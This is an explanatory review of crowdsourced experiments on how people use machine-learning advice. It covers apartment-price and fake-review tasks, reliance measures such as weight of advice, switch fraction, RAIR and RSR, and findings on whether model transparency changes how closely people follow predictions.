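# Early crowdsourced experiments on how people use machine-learning predictions

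## How an experiment with crowdworkers and a model's advice is built

Machine-learning models are programs that learn from past cases to make predictions about new ones. In many settings, a model estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend or that a patient is ill, and a judge or doctor makes the decision. Between about 2018 and 2021, several research groups studied this arrangement through online experiments. They recruited crowdworkers, people who do short tasks on the internet for pay, and asked them to make predictions with a model's help. The researchers varied what the crowdworkers could see of the model, then measured how accurate the final answers were and how closely they followed the model's predictions, which is called reliance.

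Two tasks from this work became well known. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues had crowdworkers estimate the selling prices of New York apartments. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Lai and Tan had crowdworkers tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones.

### Aversion, appreciation and a missing test

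Psychologists had compared formulas with human judgement since the 1950s, and the formulas usually predicted better. In a 2000 review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, William Grove and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. People still often preferred a human forecaster. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) traced part of this reluctance to seeing a formula make mistakes.

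In the first of five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business-school admissions officers and forecast how well past students had done. One group first saw a model's forecasts for 15 applicants beside the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts and then learned the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more applicants.

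The model outperformed the human forecasters in every condition of all five studies. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model in the admissions task, and 90–97% more in a second task about airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. In the admissions study, those who had watched only the model rated their confidence in it at 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among those who had seen nothing. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing a human forecaster over a better algorithm.

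Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported an apparently opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth) and let them revise. They told half that the number came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average. People moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they were told it came from other people. Similar gaps appeared in forecasts of song rankings and of romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

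The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because participants in the weight, song and attraction experiments had not seen a record of the algorithm's errors. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no forecasts either, also chose the algorithm more often than the human. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, and professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did. Because visible errors can reduce trust, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues later put the two apartments that their model badly overprices at the end of the session, so that distrust would not carry over to the others.

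Participants in these psychology experiments learned little about how the algorithm reached its numbers. Meanwhile, computer scientists were building models they called interpretable, meaning roughly that a user can understand them. European data-protection law added pressure by requiring "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Around 2017, critics within the field began to object that nobody had agreed on what interpretability was or how to measure it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim on this lack of agreement. They cite Tim Miller to support their view that users' behaviour should settle the question instead of the modeller's intuition, though few people had run the experiments needed to do that.

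"Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability" proposes that researchers stop treating interpretability as something they can set or measure directly. In an experiment, they can change the number of inputs a model uses, or whether users see its workings. They can then measure how these changes affect whether users can guess the model's output, follow it when it is right and catch it when it is wrong.

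### The models and their explanations

The apartment model is a linear regression. It multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number, the feature's coefficient, and adds up the results. The simpler of its two versions uses only two features:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula gives a price of $878,000 for a one-bathroom apartment of 788 square feet, which the researchers rounded to $900,000. Each coefficient is the amount that one more unit of a feature adds to the predicted price. For example, one more bathroom adds $350,000 if the floor area stays the same. A computer finds the coefficients that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to known prices, here those of apartments sold on Manhattan's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015. The other version uses six more features, including the maintenance fee and the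 distance to the subway.

The hotel-review model is a classifier whose predicted label is either "genuine" or "deceptive". Like the regression, it adds up weights, one for each word in the review, and the label depends on whether the total is above or below a threshold. The word "Chicago", for instance, counts towards "deceptive" because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city rather than the specific places that real guests mention.

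Lai and Tan used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half from TripAdvisor and half written by crowdworkers who had invented their stay. They trained the classifier on 80% of the reviews and held out the other 320 for testing. Held-out reviews give a fairer test because a model can get its training reviews right by learning chance patterns that don't appear in new ones. The classifier labelled 87% of the held-out reviews correctly, and participants later judged reviews from the same 320.

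Designers can explain a model to its users in two broad ways. One is to make the model simple enough to show in full. The apartment model is transparent to people who see its formula and coefficients, and a black box to those who see only the inputs and the resulting price. The other way is to keep a complicated model and explain single predictions afterwards, for example by highlighting the words in a review that had the most weight or by showing similar past cases with their true answers. For models without readable coefficients, a method called LIME fits a small linear model that approximates the large one around a single case, and uses the small model's weights as the explanation.

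*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) distinguishes global explanations, which describe a model's overall logic, from local explanations, which account for a single prediction. Local explanations are meant to make users cautious about a doubtful prediction by showing that the reasons for it are weak or mixed.

### One session from start to finish

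A session starts with a job posting on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The apartment study was open to workers in the United States whose past clients had approved more than 97% of their work. Lai and Tan required a 99% approval rate and at least 50 completed jobs. Nobody could take part twice.

Workers then read the instructions, which in the apartment study preview each screen and, for those who will see the transparent model, explain the formula in ordinary English. To continue, workers must correctly answer how many of the eight listed apartment features the model uses. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) also used the hotel reviews in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* and disqualified anyone who failed their attention checks. They added a question about what "deceptive" meant in the study after some people in a preliminary round assumed that an AI had written the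 fake reviews.

The worker then practises on ten apartments, shown in random order with the model's prediction for each. After entering an estimate, the worker learns what the apartment sold for, which gives some feel for the market and for the size of the model's errors. In the review study, workers practise on only three reviews and are shown the correct answers.

The worker doesn't see the true prices of the twelve test apartments. For each apartment, the worker first guesses what the model will predict, which researchers call simulation. The worker then sees the prediction, rates how likely it is to be right, and enters a final estimate of the price. In the simpler review task, the worker reads 20 reviews, with whatever help the experiment provides, and clicks "genuine" or "deceptive" for each.

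In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), participants read about a real speed date and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their own. They did this for 40 dates, and halfway through they saw how accurate they and the model had been so far.

The experiments paid workers small amounts and set pay in different ways. Workers in the first apartment experiment received a flat $2.50. Lai and Tan paid $1 plus two cents for each review judged correctly, so a worker with 11 right answers out of 20 earned $1.22 for about 11 minutes' work. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They paid $3, added five cents for each correct answer and deducted two cents for each wrong one.

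The review and speed-dating studies end with an exit survey. Lai and Tan asked workers how many reviews they thought they had judged correctly, whether the hints had influenced them, and about their age, gender, education and experience with online reviews. Yin and colleagues asked workers to rate, from one to ten, their trust in the model before and after the halfway screen. These ratings measure reported trust, which can differ from reliance because a person may rate a model highly and still overrule it.

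### Why the comparisons are informative

Each worker is randomly assigned to one version of the experiment, called a condition. Workers differ in patience, arithmetic skill and knowledge of Manhattan property. With roughly 250 people in each condition, as in the first apartment experiment, random assignment more or less evens out these differences, so a clear gap between conditions is probably due to whatever the researchers changed. That experiment had five conditions. In four of them, people saw a model that was either transparent or a black box and used either two or eight features. In the fifth, people worked without a model, and comparing the other conditions with this one shows whether the advice helps at all.

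Random assignment is less useful when the conditions differ in several ways at once. If the eight-feature model also made better predictions, people might follow it for that reason alone. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore showed everyone the same apartments with all eight features visible. Except for one deliberately odd apartment, they chose apartments for which the two models produced the same rounded price, so that only the model's presentation differed among people who had one.

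Yin and colleagues wanted to tell each participant that the model's accuracy on held-out data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, while showing all participants the same predictions. To do this without lying, they trained four models that had these accuracies on 500 held-out speed daters and made the same predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment.

Experiments cannot always follow this rule strictly. In the review study, workers judged different batches of 20 reviews, but each condition covered all 320 held-out reviews five times. The rule is harder to follow when an experiment studies the effect of the model's performance, because a model that gets 55% of cases right cannot give the same answers as one that gets all of them right. In their third experiment, Yin and colleagues let the predictions differ over the first 20 dates and compared people only on the last 20, where everyone saw the same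 predictions.

Several of the teams also pre-registered their experiments by filing their hypotheses and planned analyses on a public website before collecting data. This prevents researchers from trying many comparisons and presenting the one that worked as though they had expected it. A pre-registered hypothesis doesn't have to predict the direction of an effect. For the overpriced apartments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted only that the conditions would differ, since people who understand the model might spot its mistake or might follow it more readily. They also used a pilot to set the sample size, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the simplest transparent model and the most complex black-box one. They labeled analyses they thought of later "post hoc", and these count as weaker evidence.

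### People, tasks and the main studies

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose lay people because lay people are a large group among those who may use models or be affected by them. They chose housing because many people have thought about buying a home. Speed dating also requires no professional training, whereas bail decisions and medical diagnosis would have required experts, and dating sites already use models to suggest partners.

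The teams disagreed about how hard a task should be. Lai and colleagues argue for tasks that people find difficult. Humans set the standard in recognising objects in photographs and need little help there, but without help they do no better than chance at spotting fake reviews, where a model can pick up patterns they miss. Zhang and colleagues wanted people and the model to be about equally good at the task. Few crowdworkers have practice at guessing incomes, so the team gave them a table showing, for each attribute of a person, how many in ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000.

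The table lists the main studies by the year they first appeared. The apartment study was published later, under the same title, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021).

| Study | Year | Task | Participants | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 2018 | Apartment prices | 3,800 in four experiments | Number of features; transparent or black-box model; warnings about unusual apartments |
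| Lai and Tan | 2019 | Fake hotel reviews | 80 in each of nine main conditions | Highlighted words, similar reviews, predicted labels, statements of accuracy |
| Yin and colleagues | 2019 | Speed dating | 3,793 in three experiments | Accuracy that people were told about; accuracy that they observed; bonus pay |
| Lai and colleagues | 2020 | Fake hotel reviews | 1,440 in three experiments | Training beforehand; help during the task; type of model behind the explanations |
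| Zhang and colleagues | 2020 | Income above or below $50,000 | 72 in the first of two experiments | The model's confidence in each prediction; whether people saw the prediction; local explanations |

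## How reliance, trust and accuracy are measured

Researchers measure reliance on a model's price estimates by how far people's estimates are from the model's. A label such as "genuine" can only be right or wrong, so they measure reliance on labels by the share of cases in which people follow the model.

### Estimates in numbers

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compare up to four numbers for each apartment: the model's prediction (m), the participant's guess at that prediction (u_m), the participant's own final estimate of the price (u_a) and the actual selling price (a). They use these to calculate three measures, in which the vertical bars mean the size of a difference whatever its sign:

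- simulation error = |m − u_m|
- deviation = |m − u_a|
- prediction error = |a − u_a|

Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $1,100,000. The model predicts $1,200,000, the participant's final estimate is $1,000,000, and the apartment sold for $1,050,000. The simulation error is $100,000, the deviation is $200,000 and the prediction error is $50,000.

A small deviation means high reliance, which may be good or bad. This participant benefited from staying away from the model's prediction, which was off by $150,000. On ordinary apartments, the model was usually closer to the truth than the participants were, so a smaller deviation would have helped them. For the overpriced apartments in their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the signed difference u_a − m, which also shows whether people went above or below the model's price.

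Deviation cannot show whether the model changed anyone's mind. Imagine that the participant had first estimated $800,000 and moved up to $1,000,000 after seeing the model's $1,200,000. A second participant estimated $1,000,000 from the start and never moved. Both have a deviation of $200,000. Weight of advice tells them apart by using the estimate a person makes before seeing the prediction (u1) and the one they make afterwards (u2):

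weight of advice = |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|

The first participant closed $200,000 of a $400,000 gap, which gives a weight of 0.5. The second has a weight of 0. Someone who adopts the model's estimate outright has a weight of 1.

Weight of advice is undefined when a person's first estimate equals the model's, because the formula then divides by zero. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues excluded these cases, so their averages cover only cases where the two estimates differed. A very small gap between the estimates can also inflate the weight. If the model's estimate is $1,200,000, a person who moves from $1,190,000 to $1,220,000 has a weight of 3, although they barely changed their estimate. One analysis in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes gaps of less than five units and limits all ratios to between 0 and 1.

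Because the formula uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether someone moved towards the model's prediction or away from it. Someone who drops from $800,000 to $600,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,200,000 gets the same 0.5 as the person who moved halfway towards it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) uses the formula without absolute values, which gives −0.5 in this case.

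The measure also requires a first estimate that the model hasn't influenced. In a pilot by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants estimated an apartment's price, saw the model's prediction and revised their estimate before moving on to the next apartment. Participants who saw the transparent two-feature model made first estimates closer to its predictions, probably because they had learned its coefficients from earlier apartments. In the full experiment, participants therefore estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned that there was a model.

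### Choices between two answers

For their speed-dating task, Yin and colleagues defined two measures:

- agreement fraction = cases in which the final answer matches the model's / all cases
- switch fraction = cases in which the person first disagreed and then changed to the model's answer / cases in which the person first disagreed

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a person labels 100 hotel reviews, sees the model's label for each and may then change their answer. The model is right on 80 reviews, and the person's first answers are right on 60. When the two agree, the person always keeps their answer.

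| Before the person sees the model's label | Reviews | Person switches to the model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | – |
| Model right, person wrong | 30 | 12 |
| Model wrong, person right | 10 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 10 | – |

The person's final answers match the model's on 75 of the 100 reviews, an agreement fraction of 75%. But 60 of those answers already matched before the person saw the model's labels, so someone who ignored the model would still have agreed with it on 60%. The person switched to the model's answer on 15 of the 40 reviews where they first disagreed, a switch fraction of 37.5%. Agreement is even less informative when the task is easy. If a person and a model are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of cases even if the person never sees the model's predictions.

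In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, the average agreement fractions were between 73% and 89%, and the average switch fractions were between 20% and 60%. The factors the researchers varied also affected switching more than agreement. Before participants saw any feedback, the model's stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching and 3.6% of the variation in agreement.

Researchers can calculate a switch fraction only if people answer before they see the advice. Lai and Tan's participants gave only one answer per review, so their experiment can measure agreement with the advice but not switching. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out that people may cling to their first guess when asked to answer first, and that in many real decisions people make no separate judgement before the advice arrives. They reanalysed an image-classification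 experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, in which people who had to answer first followed the model less often and were less accurate.

### How reliance turns into accuracy

When a question has two possible answers, a person gets it right either by following the model when it is right or by rejecting its answer when it is wrong. Let A be the model's accuracy, f_c the rate at which the person follows the model when it is right, and f_w the rate when it is wrong.

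The model is right in a share A of cases, and the person follows it in f_c of those, which contributes A·f_c to their accuracy. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − A, and the person rejects its answer in 1 − f_w of those. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer always leaves the right one. Therefore:

human accuracy = A·f_c + (1 − A)·(1 − f_w)

In the invented example, the person's final answer matches the model's on 62 of the 80 reviews it labels correctly and on 13 of the 20 it gets wrong. So f_c is 0.775, f_w is 0.65, and the person's accuracy with the model is 0.8 × 0.775 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.65) = 0.69, compared with 0.60 alone.

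Now suppose that people have no idea when the model is right, and follow it at the same rate f in both kinds of case. The formula becomes:

human accuracy = (1 − A) + (2A − 1)·f

Schoeffer and colleagues derive this result and note that people's accuracy rises linearly with f whenever the model is right more than half the time. With a model that is 80% accurate, people who choose at random which answers to follow get 50% right if they follow half of them, 62% if they follow 70%, and 74% if they follow 90%. Their accuracy rises by 24 percentage points although they are no better at spotting the model's mistakes. For people who can spot some of the mistakes, an equal increase in f_c and f_w also raises accuracy if A is above one half.

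A person can also reach 74% accuracy by following 75% of the model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. This selective follower agrees with the model on 66% of cases, compared with 90% for the person who follows at random. The two are equally accurate, and only the gap between f_c and f_w shows that the selective follower can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

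People who cannot tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones can match its accuracy by always following it, but on average they can't exceed it. To beat the model, a person must reject more wrong answers than right ones. This is hard when the model is accurate, because it gives few wrong answers. If a model is 80% accurate, someone who rejects 10% of its right answers must reject more than 40% of its wrong ones to beat it.

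In a short session, a person may also beat the model by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten decisions with a model that is right on seven. A person who follows seven of its answers, chosen at random, has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the model.

### Behaviour and reported trust

Yin and colleagues use the word "trust" for the agreement fraction, the switch fraction and participants' ratings from one to ten. Later authors usually distinguish trust from reliance. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude. Its example is a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides the advice is still the best option available. Schoeffer and colleagues add that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence affect whether people follow advice, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for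 reliance.

Ratings and behaviour often change together, as they did in all three of Yin and colleagues' experiments, but not always. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first apartment experiment, people with the transparent two-feature model rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-feature black box. Yet the two groups' estimates deviated from the model's by the same amount on average. When the researchers repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices, the difference in confidence was no longer significant, and deviation was again about the same in both groups.

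*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. This moderate correlation leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained, so a questionnaire cannot replace a record of what people did.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

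Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The simplest measures are the rates f_w and 1 − f_c, respectively. In the example of the 100 reviews, these are 65% and 22.5%.

Schemmer and colleagues object that such rates mix influence with coincidence. Of the 13 reviews on which the person ended up sharing the model's mistake, the model talked them out of a right answer on only three. They had got the other ten wrong by themselves. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for an answer before and after the advice, and count only cases in which the person and the model at first disagree. They propose a pair of measures:

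- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person was wrong, the model was right and the person changed to the right answer / all cases in which the person was at first wrong and the model right
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person was right, the model was wrong and the person kept the right answer / all cases in which the person was at first right and the model wrong

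RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both. In the example, RAIR is 12 out of 30, or 40%, and RSR is 7 out of 10, or 70%. With two options, RAIR is the switch fraction when the model is right, and 1 − RSR is the switch fraction when it is wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people recruited online, who each judged 16 hotel reviews. Their classifier was 86% accurate overall, but they picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half. This makes A 0.5 and the term 2A − 1 zero, so people couldn't gain accuracy just by following the model more. Half of the participants saw only the predicted label, and the other half also saw highlighted words.

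| | Label only | Label and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in RAIR was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the small fall in RSR was well within chance. When people in the label-only group disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 30% of the time if it was right and 28% of the time if it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answer whatever the advice. Schemmer and colleagues take this group's high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates suggest otherwise. With highlighted words, the rates were 39% and 31%, which is at least some sign that people could tell right advice from wrong.

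Reporting only one of the two measures can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than feature-only explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation. A researcher who looked only at RAIR would have recommended the examples without noticing that participants who saw them also accepted more bad advice than those who saw no explanation.

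Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) do not show how much reliance is appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for complementary performance, in which the person and the model together do better than either alone. Neither group in their study achieved it.

### Measures in use in 2026

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice, most published between 2023 and 2025. In 20 of the 22, people gave an answer before seeing the advice.

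| Measure | Studies using it, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy in cases of initial disagreement | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

These counts do not cover the whole field, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. They argue that those measures show how much people rely on advice but not whether that reliance is appropriate.

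The studies in the review differ in which cases they count. Ten use an older method that judges every final answer by whether the advice was right. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and leave out cases where the person and the model initially agreed. The remaining two follow Cabitza and colleagues and classify every case by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful. If a person and a model both start with the wrong answer and the person keeps it, the older method counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' method excludes it.

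Definitions also use different denominators. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right answers that people abandon because of the advice, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. For the person with the 100 reviews, that is 3 out of 40, or 7.5%. Dividing the same 3 by the ten cases in which the person was right and the model was wrong gives 30%, and the simple rate f_w gives 65%. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

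Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance and under-reliance by a person's overall behaviour instead of by single cases. In their definition, people over-rely if the share of answers they follow is larger than the model's accuracy, and under-rely if it is smaller. The person in the example therefore under-relies, because they followed 75% of the answers from a model that is right 80% of the time.

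*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same conflict in published results. When people with a model's help do better than people alone but worse than the model, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who count case by case often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which looks like too much reliance.

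Guo and colleagues trace the problem to judging each decision by its outcome. Following a model that is very likely to be right is sensible, even if the model turns out to be wrong. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the model's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then compare people with an ideal decision-maker to measure two losses separately. One comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and the other from following it in the wrong cases. The two losses have different remedies. Telling people how accurate the model is may help correct a mistaken general opinion of it, but people who don't weigh up each case may need stronger incentives or a better display.

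*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) suggests either dropping the term "appropriate reliance" or judging reliance by people's strategy instead of the outcome. It describes an image task with 1,000 possible answers and two imaginary users, Avery and Blake, who can both tell perfectly when the model is right and follow it only then. Their reliance looks nearly perfect, but Avery's expected accuracy is 82% and Blake's is 55%, because with so many options, a user who rejects a wrong answer may still not find the right one. The paper recommends overall performance as the main goal.

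Nearly all these measures assume that each case has one known right answer and that people either accept or reject the advice. Raees and Papangelis note that these assumptions fit generative AI poorly, since a written answer may be partly right and users can keep some of it and change the rest. They found little work on measuring appropriate reliance on generative AI.

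## Showing a model's internals: the apartment price experiments

Researchers who build interpretable models usually hope that people who can see how a model works will use its predictions better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with apartment prices. They expected people who saw the transparent two-feature model to be the best at guessing its predictions, and to follow it more closely than others followed the eight-feature black box. Both experiments that tested the first hypothesis supported it. Three experiments, with 3,000 participants in total, tested the second on ordinary apartments, and none supported it.

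### Two models with the same predictions

Two models that use different features normally make different predictions, so the researchers built the larger model around the smaller one. They fitted the two-feature formula first and rounded its coefficients. They then kept those coefficients fixed and fitted only the coefficients for the six other features: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. These six features add very little information about the price beyond floor area and bathrooms, and both models account for 82% of the variation in selling prices.

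Participants saw every prediction rounded to the nearest $100,000, which hid the remaining differences. For example, the first test apartment has one bathroom and 925 square feet, and had sold for $925,000. The two-feature formula gives $1,015,000 and the eight-feature formula gives $957,560, so both groups saw $1,000,000.

The researchers also wanted the model's mistakes to be representative. They drew 5,000 random sets of ten apartments, ranked the model's errors within each set, and averaged the errors at each rank. This gave ten typical errors, ranging from $500,000 too low to $300,000 too high, with two errors of zero. For each error, they picked two apartments at random, one for the practice round and one for the test. Participants therefore practised with a model about as reliable as the one they later used.

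Participants shown a black-box model saw arrows running from some of the apartment's features into a box labelled "model", so they knew which features the model used but not how much weight each one had.

Everyone could see all eight features of an apartment, so people with a two-feature model had information that the model didn't use. Psychologists call this the "broken leg problem", after an imaginary model that predicts very well whether someone will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that users of real models are often in this position. For instance, one model for pretrial release decisions uses seven yes-or-no facts about a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court, while the judge can also see the defendant and hear their answers.

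### Understanding the model without following it

Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants. Experiment 2 repeated it with 750 new ones, because people who don't know Manhattan might have reacted to its unusually high prices rather than to the model. The researchers divided all prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought them close to the median for the United States, and adjusted the formulas to match.

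The table gives the averages, in thousands of dollars, that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report for the ten typical apartments. They separately analysed the two overpriced apartments that came at the end of the session.

| What people saw | Simulation error, Exp. 1 | Deviation, Exp. 1 | Prediction error, Exp. 1 | Simulation error, Exp. 2 | Deviation, Exp. 2 | Prediction error, Exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
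| Transparent, two features | 132 | 155 | 233 | 12 | 14 | 22 |
| Transparent, eight features | 261 | 164 | 248 | 26 | 16 | 26 |
| Black box, two features | 206 | 144 | 232 | 20 | 14 | 23 |
| Black box, eight features | 239 | 151 | 234 | 22 | 14 | 23 |
| No model | – | – | 331 | – | – | 31 |

Seeing the model's coefficients helped people guess its prediction only when the model had two features. In Experiment 1, it reduced the average error in their guesses for the two-feature model from $206,000 to $132,000. For the eight-feature model, people who saw the coefficients guessed slightly worse than people who didn't.

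Even $132,000 is a large error for people who could see the formula. Anyone who did the multiplication would always have come within $50,000 of the rounded prediction. Many participants must have estimated by eye or ignored the formula.

Guessing the model's predictions more accurately did not bring people's own estimates closer to them. In Experiment 1, final estimates differed from the model's predictions by an average of $155,000 for people with the transparent two-feature model and $151,000 for people with the eight-feature black box. Chance could easily explain this difference and the one in Experiment 2.

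People with any of the models predicted prices much more accurately than people with none. In Experiment 1, people who worked alone were off by $331,000 on average, and people with a model by about $237,000. Copying the model's predictions would have reduced the error to about $165,000, based on the published predictions and sale prices. People therefore got a little over half of the improvement they could have had by copying the model, and on average their adjustments made its predictions worse. Similarly, in Experiment 2, people with a model were off by $22,000 to $26,000, and copying it would have reduced the error to roughly $17,000.

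### A difference in confidence that did not recur

In Experiment 1, people shown the transparent two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people shown the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely. If the researchers had asked only about confidence, they might have concluded that transparency increased reliance.

The evidence for the difference in ratings was weak. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had registered no hypothesis about it, and it shrank from 0.23 standard deviations in Experiment 1 to 0.07 in Experiment 2. Experiment 2 had fewer participants, but probably enough to detect a difference as large as the first one.

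The researchers did not establish why confidence rose. The rating screen showed each person's guess at the prediction next to the prediction itself, so people who could simulate the model may have been reassured by seeing fewer surprises. But people also simulated the transparent two-feature model best in Experiment 2, where their confidence was hardly any higher. A small difference in one experiment is weak evidence that transparency makes people more confident in a model.

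### First estimates and a "human expert"

In Experiment 3, the researchers measured weight of advice as well as deviation. They recruited 1,000 new people and returned to Manhattan prices. Participants practised on three apartments without a model, then gave first estimates for all twelve test apartments. They then saw each apartment again with their first estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final estimate. They did not have to guess what the model would predict.

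A fifth group saw the same screens as the group with the eight-feature black box, but with the label "Human Expert" instead of "Model".

| What people saw | Deviation | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent, two features | $123,000 | 0.64 |
| Transparent, eight features | $125,000 | 0.64 |
| Black box, two features | $142,000 | 0.55 |
| Black box, eight features | $131,000 | 0.60 |
| "Human expert", eight features | $127,000 | 0.61 |

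People in every group moved more than halfway towards the advice. Neither measure differed significantly between the transparent two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, which was the comparison the researchers had planned.

A broader comparison in the statistical appendix complicates this result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared both transparent models with both black boxes and found that people with a transparent model had a significantly higher weight of advice, about 0.64 compared with 0.58 (p = 0.001). These participants' final estimates were also about $12,000 closer to the model's predictions (p = 0.04). The paper's introduction reports no significant differences between the conditions in Experiment 3, which is true of the planned comparison but not of this broader one.

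The effect was reversed in Experiment 1, where people with a transparent model ended up about $12,000 further from its predictions than people with a black box (p = 0.02). The order of the steps may explain the difference, since people in Experiment 1 guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, while people in Experiment 3 had already committed to a price. No experiment varied the order to test this. The $12,000 is about 1% of the average price of these apartments, so transparency had at most a small effect on how closely people followed the model.

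The "human expert" label made no measurable difference. This seems to conflict with the finding by Logg and colleagues that participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the label mattered less in their experiment because participants became familiar with the advice over twelve apartments.

One weakness of that explanation is that participants in Experiment 3 practised without the model and did not learn the true prices of the test apartments as they went along, so they could judge whether the advice looked plausible but had no record of its accuracy. How the human adviser was described may matter more. In the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, the human advice was the average guess of earlier participants, and people may reasonably give more weight to an expert than to a crowd of strangers.

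### Why eight visible coefficients did worst

In Experiments 1 and 2, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst on every measure. Their guesses of the model's predictions were the least accurate, and their own price estimates were furthest from both the model's predictions and the actual prices. But the accuracy of price estimates differed between the best and worst groups that had a model by only $16,000 in Experiment 1 (roughly 1% of the average price) and $4,000 in Experiment 2 (roughly 3%).

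Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. They mean that a crowded screen draws attention away from the apartment itself, not that people have too much to hold in memory.

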